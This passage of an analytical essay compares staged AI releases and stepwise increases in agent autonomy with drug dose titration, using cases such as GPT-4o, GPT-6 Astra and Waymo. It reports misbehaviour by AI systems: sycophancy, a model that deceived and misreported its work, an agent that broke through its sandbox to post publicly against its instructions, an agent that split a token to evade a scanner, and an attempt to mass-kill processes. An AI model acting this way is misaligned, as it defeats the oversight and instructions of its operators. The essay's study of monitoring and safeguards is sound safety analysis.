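A company releasing a new AI model is in a similar position to the investigators in London and Rennes, because no earlier user's experience shows where harm begins. A model here is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that has learned from huge amounts of text and other data to answer questions, write software or carry out tasks. Companies often use staged release, giving a model first to a few users or with limited functions, then more widely as evidence comes in. Many have also set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards.

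### What to count as the dose

Harm is easier to identify in AI than the dose or the reading. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. The companies' most common worries are that models will help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or will automate AI research and so speed up everything else. The readings are test results and whatever the company learns by monitoring how people use the model.

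There are several candidates for the dose.

| Candidate | When the company knows it | Can the company lower it later? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Before training | No | Better methods get more ability from the same computing power |
| Test scores | After training | Only by changing the model | The company can't set them directly |
| Access (who may use the model, and for what) | Before release | Yes, unless other people have copies | The same access carries more risk with a more capable model |

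The computing power used to train a model is the closest equivalent to a dose in milligrams, since the company chooses it in advance. But the same amount of computing power can produce models of different capability, just as the Australian phenytoin capsules could deliver different amounts of drug at the same labelled dose. Companies therefore use "effective compute", which also counts improvements in training methods. This measure still leaves out what a company adds to a finished model with further training or better tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to count those additions in months because it had no way to measure them.

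Test scores are more like blood levels than doses, because a company learns them only after training the model. So the comparison with medicine works best if computing power is the dose during training and access is the dose at release. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies, which METR quotes, accepts computing power, access, the passage of time and the tools a model can use as triggers for new tests.

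### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. It withheld the larger versions because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's own account, describes how it released them over nine months. The versions differed in the number of parameters, the internal values adjusted during training.

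| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Increase from the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 2.9 times |
| August | 774 million | 2.2 times |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1.9 times |

OpenAI used the time between releases to look for misuse and to work with outside researchers. It found "minimal evidence of misuse", which was one of its reasons for releasing the two largest versions. In May it also published sample text from all four versions so others could build tools to detect machine-written text.

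That finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because the smaller versions may not have been good enough to be worth misusing. If so, their record is little help in predicting misuse of the larger ones. Similarly, the groups in Rennes who stayed well on 20 mg were a poor guide to the effects of 50 mg. OpenAI also couldn't have withdrawn a version, because it had published the parameters and anyone could keep a copy.

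A company can also lose control of the release schedule. In 2022 Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's computers before publishing the parameters, but someone leaked them after 12 days. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that serious research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Many companies now keep their best models' parameters private and sell access over the internet, so a staged release usually means widening access to a single model.

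### Testing intervals and safety buffers

Anthropic published the first company policy with capability thresholds in September 2023. It called for new tests each time effective compute grew fourfold or three months of other improvements built up. It also included a sixfold safety buffer, so the tests should give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a dangerous ability would appear.

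The buffer between the warning signs and the dangerous ability has to be larger than the interval between tests. Suppose the warning signs appear at an effective compute of 1 and the dangerous ability at 6. If the company tests at every fourfold increase, a model tested just below 1 passes, and the next test, just below 4, detects the warning signs before the dangerous ability appears. If the company tested only at every eightfold increase, it could go from a clean result to a dangerous model with no test in between.

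Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. The company also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. The first reason is hard to dispute. A sixfold buffer protects people only if the tests detect early signs of the relevant ability, just as the 500-fold margin in London depended on monkeys reacting like people.

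Other companies chose different intervals. According to METR, Naver aimed at the end of 2025 to test every three months, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold. Microsoft aimed to test at least every six months, and Google DeepMind repeated its assessment when a model gained meaningful new abilities. Nine of the twelve policies included capability thresholds, and eight included conditions for halting development.

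Most thresholds are described in words, so people can disagree about whether a model has crossed them. xAI is an exception. It required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These limits are easy to check, but a numerical limit isn't necessarily strict, since a model that was dishonest 49 per cent of the time on MASK would still pass.

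The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Under the framework, OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

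### What Anthropic's rewrite changed

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, besides testing, Anthropic's earlier policies committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic removed this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Firstpost reports that it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

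The version in force since July 2026 requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or bring about a dramatic acceleration of AI progress:

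- Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- All the competitors that have such models, or soon will, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Anthropic has not committed to delay if it is in a close race with a rival whose safeguards are poor, although it would "strongly consider" doing so. It reasons that if careful companies stop, careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research. But each company can make the same argument about the others, and if all of them do, none will stop. A doctor titrating lithium doesn't face this problem, because no competitor is giving the same patient lithium.

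Governments have begun to make parts of these policies compulsory. METR notes that a California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and that the European code calls for updated reports on a company's most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit these rules. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, so it matters less exactly when the model crosses it.

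### When small steps need more care

Staging a release may achieve little if the new model is only slightly better than what people already have. Someone who wants to misuse it can get almost as much help from the old model or a competitor's. Staging matters more when a model is close to gaining an ability that could cause a catastrophe, because a small advance could then make a large difference. It also matters more when the company can't reliably block misuse or its tests are poor, since the first users may reveal problems the company has no other way to find.

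Phenytoin works in a similar way, but a doctor can use blood tests to find where a patient's curve steepens. AI companies don't know how close their models are to the steep part, so they can't safely assume that a small advance is harmless.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, makes the more optimistic argument that misuse is relatively low-stakes if a company can withdraw the model, because small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse. This seems reasonable for fraud or ordinary hacking, where many small cases are likely to come before a large one. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because the first successful attack could be catastrophic, and the attacker would keep what they had already learned even if the company withdrew the model.

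### The GPT-4o update

A small change can also cause harm that nobody was testing for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. The company had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, and expected this one to be fairly subtle. But the new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

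OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks it made before the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some thought that it "felt" slightly off |
| Test for flattery | None existed |

OpenAI released an update with good results even though a few testers had a negative impression of it that they couldn't quantify. It later called this the wrong decision.

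The trial with a small number of users was a staged release, and its result was misleading. OpenAI judged such trials partly by how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It had also used such clicks as a new reward signal when training the update, and people tend to click thumbs-up when a model agrees with them. The ratings that should have revealed the problem were therefore likely to improve as it got worse. A trial with ten times as many users would probably have produced the same misleading result with less random error.

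OpenAI had also tested each change separately, and each had looked beneficial. It suspects that the changes together caused the flattery by weakening the main reward signal that had kept it in check. Drug interactions can cause a similar problem, where two doses that are safe separately are harmful together.

The withdrawal was quick:

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI began releasing the update, and finished the next day.
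- Sunday 27 April: after two days of monitoring, the company concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the effect.
- Monday 28 April: OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users were therefore exposed to the update for up to about five days. A company that runs the model on its own computers can reduce users' exposure far faster than the body clears digoxin. But the company had released this update to everyone within two days, and any harm to a person who acted on the model's advice would have lasted after the rollback.

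OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative, and to consider adding a phase in which volunteers try a model early.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was a more serious test of capability thresholds. On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

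OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned training run while it ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. This is close to titration, because the results of a smaller step informed the decision on a larger one. Astra work that met the new security rules continued, while a significant amount of other work stayed paused.

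OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at the Critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. By then the company was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company that changes its rules as its model reaches a threshold is deciding for itself how strictly they apply, though rules written well before that point may well need changing.

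Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Astra came out on 3 September. OpenAI gave its full cyber abilities only to a small group of "alpha testers", which according to Fortune (2026) included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI did not name the organisations. In effect, it gave users different levels of access to the same model, much as a doctor gives patients different doses of the same drug.

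Releasing a model to defenders first gives them time to find and fix flaws before attackers can use it too. But it provides little evidence about what would happen if everyone had full access, because they were chosen for being unlikely to misuse it. Early drug trials have a similar weakness when the volunteers are young and healthy but the eventual patients are old and ill.

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the launch. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model carried on with tasks without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe.

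The same model was less likely to give up when a task became difficult, which was an improvement. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. If training for persistence also makes a model more willing to overstep, the benefit and harm come from the same change, as they do with digoxin, and it would be hard to increase one without the other.

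Unlike in the GPT-4o case, OpenAI acted on the warning before any customer had used the model. That is good evidence that tests can stop a commercially important release. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but the press accounts give neither its scores nor the pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how strict the standard was or how far the model fell short. OpenAI will keep building on the same underlying model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It plans to find the cause of the problem and to train the model with rewards for the right behaviour. The next tests will have to show whether the model has stopped overstepping its limits or has only become better at passing tests.

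### Predicting the next step

Companies would need less caution if they could use smaller models to predict what a larger one will do, and for some measures they can. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI says it used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict how well GPT-4 would guess the next piece of text. It also predicted the model's score on a set of programming problems. Other abilities were harder to predict. On one test of reasoning about bets, models had been getting worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

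Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected many tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tasks. For example, a model might get credit for a ten-step task only if all ten steps are right.

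| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Researchers see steady improvement when they measure single steps, but almost none and then a steep climb when they measure whole tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the underlying ability may grow smoothly, so a company that scores single steps has a better chance of predicting a jump in whole-task performance. But a cyberattack usually works only if every stage does, so the harm may still rise suddenly.

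Predictions also have to start from an accurate picture of the current model. OpenAI treats the result of any single test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out. A model may also behave differently if it recognises it is being tested.

### Tests that stop working

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, launched it in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7 per cent for Astra on 3 September. Different companies built these models using different training methods, so the scores don't trace a dose-response curve for any one of them. But a score near zero doesn't show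 how close a model is to succeeding, and anyone who took the March score to mean that such abilities were years away would have been wrong within months.

The foundation's figure of 62.7 per cent comes from its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what information the model has available. Clotting times also depended on the reagent, but AI testing has no equivalent of the INR to convert one result into the other. The standard harness allows fair comparisons between models, but a company judging danger should look at the higher score, because a determined user will also look for the best harness.

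Tests can also become unreliable at the top of their range. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A phenytoin test with the same fault might be accurate up to 20 mg/l but unable to distinguish 25 from 45, in the range where the difference matters most.

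Models keep improving while researchers develop better tests. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon, the length of tasks that models can complete, had doubled about every three months since 2024. Later estimates from other groups are closer to four months. At those rates, the horizon would grow roughly threefold or fourfold in the six months that can pass between two of Anthropic's risk reports.

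Anthropic (2026) gives biology as an example. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, because knowing the facts is different from being able to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are already available. A doctor in the same position would get the blood level for one dose after the patient had already started a higher one.

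## Giving AI systems more autonomy in steps

A company can't easily make a trained model less capable, but it can change how much the model may do without a person's approval. The same model might suggest changes to a program for someone to accept, or edit and run the program by itself for hours. Developers use the word "agent" for a system that acts through tools, for example by running code or sending messages.

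Like access, autonomy can therefore serve as the dose, and the person in charge can lower it within seconds. But it has no single unit like the milligram, because it depends on which actions the agent may take, how long it may work and who checks the results. Upgrading the model can also raise the risk even if these settings stay the same.

### Scales of autonomy

Several groups have proposed scales for raising autonomy in steps. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes one for agents that learn to work like a particular professional. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) adapts the levels that engineers use for driving automation to hospital paperwork, such as arranging a patient's move to a nursing facility. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes a third scale for systems that check clinical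 recommendations.

| Proposal | Agent only watches or drafts | Person reviews before anything happens | Agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | Pre-L0: observes. L0: drafts in isolation | L1: proposes outputs for approval | L2: acts under continuous monitoring |
| Wu and colleagues | Level 0: drafts actions | Level 1: acts after approval | Level 2: handles defined, low-risk administrative tasks |
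| Zabolotnii and colleagues | Level 1: flags problems | Level 2: recommends | Level 3: acts in clearly defined uses |

Weber and Taneja set the level of autonomy separately for each skill, so an agent might send appointment reminders on its own but still need approval for a contract. Wu and colleagues also set it separately for each hospital unit. This makes sense because a good record at one task is little evidence of how well an agent will do another.

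An AI system's autonomy can also be limited to certain conditions. A driverless car, for example, is designed to work only under specific conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. *Safe-SDL* (2026) applies this idea to laboratories run by AI, where the limits might cover temperature, pressure and which chemicals may be mixed. Software checks each planned step against the limits before the equipment carries it out.

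### A rule for promotion

Weber and Taneja argue that existing scales describe the levels but not what evidence should move an agent from one to the next. Their own rule divides an agent's work on one skill into windows, each containing the same number of consecutive outputs. For each window,

correction rate = outputs that a person had to correct / all outputs in the window

An agent can start drafting once a person has watched it observe for a while and agrees. Each later promotion has these conditions:

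- the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier;
- the rate is at or below a fixed limit;
- if a validated automatic quality score exists, a large enough share of the outputs reaches the required score;
- a person authorises the promotion.

The agent automatically drops a level if its correction rate rises above a second limit, or if its requests become too unlike those it has handled before. To regain the level, it has to meet all the conditions again, including getting a new authorisation.

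Weber and Taneja do not specify the window size or the limits. Suppose a window has 50 outputs and the limit for promotion is 4 per cent.

| Window | Corrections | Correction rate | Rate three windows earlier | Meets both conditions on corrections? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20% | – | No |
| 2 | 6 | 12% | – | No |
| 3 | 4 | 8% | – | No |
| 4 | 2 | 4% | 20% | Yes |

With windows this small, an agent can qualify by luck. If each of its outputs has a 10 per cent chance of needing a correction, it has about a one in ten chance of meeting both conditions at any one check, and about a two in three chance of meeting them at least once in ten checks. With 500 outputs in each window, it would almost never qualify.

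The rule can also hold back a good agent. An agent that needed no corrections from the start could never meet the first condition, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. A simple fix would be to drop the requirement for improvement once the rate has stayed under the limit for several windows.

The hardest problem is that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. Weber and Taneja therefore recommend occasionally planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.

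### Which rules have been tested

In a small pilot, Weber and Taneja gave a model 40 to 60 prompts in each part of the experiment, and a second model scored the answers from 0 to 1. When the topics changed, the average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, and a different way of combining answers brought it back to 0.957. This gives some reason to think that software can detect a fall in quality and respond, but the pilot did not test giving agents more autonomy, and Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals.

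To test whether their system could block faulty actions, Wu and colleagues altered proposed actions in five ways, such as inventing a policy number or marking unfinished work as complete. The system caught 91.1 per cent of 1,000 altered proposals based on synthetic patients and 87.4 per cent of 500 based on hospital records. But Wu and colleagues derived the faults from the system's own checks, so real mistakes might be harder to catch. No proposal reached approval, partly because the records lacked required forms. The test therefore gives no evidence about when an agent should be given more autonomy.

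A trial planned at Duke University would introduce the system to hospital units at random times. Each unit would start with drafts that nobody acts on, then move to actions that need a person's approval. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the trial would not let the agent act alone. Zabolotnii and colleagues' scale is also a proposal, and would require "convincing" confirmation of safe behaviour before its last step.

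### How much autonomy users give

People already give agents more autonomy without following any of these rules. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, usually works for only about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. But the longest 0.1 per cent of runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These runs lengthened steadily, without jumping when new models came out, which suggests that they grew partly because users became more willing to leave the agent alone.

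| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval for its actions | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from approving each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the people who reach hundreds of sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. More interruptions could also mean that the agent makes more mistakes on the harder work that experienced users give it.

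*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, with about five for people who seemed new to the subject and twelve for experts. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

Approving each action may protect users less than it seems to. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, replacing one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of these commands, while an automatic check blocked 89 per cent of them. The testers' catch rate fell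 from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic had a product to promote. Still, the fall from 17 to 5 per cent is a reason for caution about any promotion rule based on corrections. If an agent made a serious mistake in 20 per cent of its outputs and its reviewers tired at the same rate as the testers, its correction rate would fall from 3.4 to 1 per cent. It would then meet both of Weber and Taneja's conditions on corrections without having improved.

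Anthropic made the automatic check the default for many users in August 2026. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This automatic reduction in autonomy is already in wide use, but the published tests cover the check and not the fallback. A user who has just seen several blocked actions may look more closely than the testers did, or may be impatient to continue.

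### What a clean record allows

Suppose that an agent completes 300 tasks without harm. If each task has the same chance p of causing harm, independently of the others, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes 300 tasks without causing harm, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate of harm is about 3/300, or 1 per cent. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The true rate may be far lower, but an agent that caused harm in 1 per cent of tasks would have about a one in twenty chance of completing 300 tasks without causing any.

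| Clean tasks | Upper limit on the rate of harm | Harmful events this allows in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

One harmful event among the 300 tasks would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent. The same reasoning applies to drug trials. In Rennes, six people took 20 mg a day without serious harm, but by the exact formula that result was compatible with a risk of up to 39 per cent at that dose.

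The calculation assumes that reviewers would notice any harm. If they noticed only 13.6 per cent of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 7 per cent even after 300 apparently clean tasks. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. If an agent makes the same kind of edit to the same program 300 times, its record contains much less information than 300 varied tasks would.

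Even a long and accurate record applies only to the conditions under which it was collected. While a person approves each action, the record reflects the work of both the agent and the reviewer, and some tasks may have gone well only because the reviewer rejected a bad step. Without the reviewer, those steps would be carried out. To estimate how often that would cause harm, a company needs to count the harmful actions that the agent proposed as well as those that took effect.

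Wider permissions also allow new kinds of harm. An agent that can only read files can't delete them, however many tasks it completes. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to cause harm. If each action has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm, a task of ten actions has a 1 per cent chance and a task of 100 actions has a 9.5 per cent chance.

Replacing the model can also make an old record misleading, so Wu and colleagues' system sets a new monitoring baseline whenever the model changes.

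### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have the best outcome data of any AI system with this much autonomy, because companies can count crashes and miles and compare them with those of human drivers. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far these cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Crashes in the United States were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the same 3/n reasoning, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher.

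Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is close to RAND's figure, but RAND's calculation assumes no deaths, while Waymo's published comparison counts crashes that cause death or serious injury. Such crashes are more common than fatal crashes alone, so a company needs fewer miles to estimate how often they happen. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer of them than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury.

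The evidence is weaker for newer cities. In three of them, Waymo reports no crash with a serious injury or death.

| City | Miles without a driver | Highest serious-crash rate the record allows (per million miles) | Human rate (per million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The third column divides 3 by the number of miles in millions. In Los Angeles, the clean record is enough to show that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than people do. The Atlanta record isn't enough to show this, although Waymo's data on less serious injuries there also favour its cars.

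The latest peer-reviewed study listed by Waymo, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers and 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians. Waymo researchers wrote the study, but they used federally required crash reports, and outsiders can download the data.

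A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, supports the overall result. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared the kinds of crashes people typically report to the police, and found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers in four cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) breaks this down by city, with 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own data show 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures can be right, because IIHS also counted crashes in which nobody was hurt.

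Waymo expanded its service in stages. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.14 million miles in three cities up to October 2023. By June 2026, the company's comparison covered five urban areas. Weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek.

Kusano and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's figure to June 2026 is 0.67, about 60 per cent higher. The earlier rate represents only about three crashes, so chance could explain the difference, and the mix of cities changed, so the cars didn't necessarily become less safe. The later rate is still far below the human rate of 3.77. But anyone who had used the first rate to predict injuries in the larger service would have expected too few.

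Waymo's safety comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Driving more miles on dry city streets can't establish how the cars would handle a snowy freeway.

### Agents inside AI companies

AI companies often give their newest agents to their own staff before anyone else. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment and notes that the public knows very little about it. A model used inside a company may have fewer safeguards than the version customers get, and it may have access to valuable computers and research. The paper recommends that companies set access levels by what each person or system needs and create an internal board to oversee these decisions.

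Anthropic reported that between August and December 2025, the average number of times its staff stepped in during a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The rising success rate makes it less likely that staff had just stopped paying attention. Anthropic has also described near misses. In one long session, the agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and delete training jobs running on hundreds of processors, but the automatic check stopped it.

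OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the fullest account of a company reducing an agent's autonomy and then restoring it. The model could work on one problem for very long periods, and OpenAI had earlier announced that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. When a limited number of staff used it under monitoring, it behaved in ways the company's tests had not revealed.

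In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to keep it from the internet, and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier.

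In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an authentication token, a kind of digital key, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never processed the whole token. Checking each action separately could easily miss this, because the harm came from the sequence of actions.

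OpenAI paused internal access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. Pausing access was quick, but it couldn't undo everything. OpenAI soon withdrew the GitHub post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in several record-setting entries.

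Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and the company rated all the ones they missed as low severity. One of these was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran. Luck was part of why it did no harm, so the low rating seems generous.

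OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks it replayed or what share of unwanted actions the safeguards caught. It also designed the safeguards in response to these same incidents, so good results on them are weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle new ones. Anthropic used a stronger method to test its automatic check. Apollo Research, an outside firm, retested the check on attacks that Anthropic had never seen and found that the improved version caught about half of the attacks the check had previously missed.

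OpenAI reports no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after the restart, though in the same month its agents broke into Hugging Face during a separate test. Without the number of sessions, outsiders can't calculate how high the failure rate could still be. If there were 300 independent sessions with no failures, the rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. Even at that rate, a small number of closely watched sessions would produce few failures while OpenAI gathered more evidence, which is the case for restoring only limited access.

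## Which conditions of dose feedback AI meets

Feedback lets doctors use digoxin, warfarin, lithium and phenytoin fairly safely, but it didn't protect the volunteers in London and Rennes. AI developers raise a model's capability in steps through training, and its autonomy in steps through wider permissions. The table compares both with these six drug cases.

| Case | What people measure | Delay | Shape of the curve | Does stepping back work? | Evidence that monitoring helps |
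|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digoxin | Blood level | About a week | Level follows dose, but safe and toxic levels overlap | Usually, though stopping may worsen heart failure | A non-randomised comparison |
| Warfarin | Clotting time (INR) | 3 to 7 days or more | Brain bleeding climbs steeply at high INRs | Yes, faster with vitamin K | Randomised trials of home testing found fewer clots |
| Lithium | Blood level; kidney, thyroid and calcium tests | Days for the level, years for the kidneys | Level follows dose until the kidneys slow | Yes for the level, less clearly for the kidneys | Indirect, from trials of different levels |
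| Phenytoin | Blood level | 6 days to over two months | Steepens near the top of the range | Yes, but sometimes slowly | Trials found no benefit, but few patients took phenytoin |
| TGN1412 | Symptoms, blood proteins | About an hour | Severe harm at the first dose | No | None |
| BIA 10-2474 | Symptoms, blood levels | Five days | No serious harm at 20 mg a day, a death at 50 mg | No | None |
| AI capability | Test scores, reports of misuse | Hours to months | Unknown, with some sudden jumps | Only if the company keeps control of the model | Single cases, such as the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra |
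| AI autonomy | Corrections, blocked actions, accidents | Seconds to months | Unknown, but longer tasks carry more risk | Yes for permissions, often not for completed actions | An automatic check caught most planted commands |

The argument for measuring phenytoin blood levels is based largely on an equation. AI developers have no equivalent equation, so they depend more on what they observe.

Dosing by feedback needs seven conditions, and each of them failed in at least one of the drug cases:

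- The reading tracks the harm. Lithium levels stayed normal while patients' kidneys declined.
- Small steps have small effects. The same 50 mg increase in phenytoin can add 4 mg/l to the blood level or 25.
- The response arrives before the next step. In London, most of the men had received the antibody before anyone could have felt ill.
- Harm at any one step is limited, and people can undo the step. Nobody could undo the brain injuries in Rennes.
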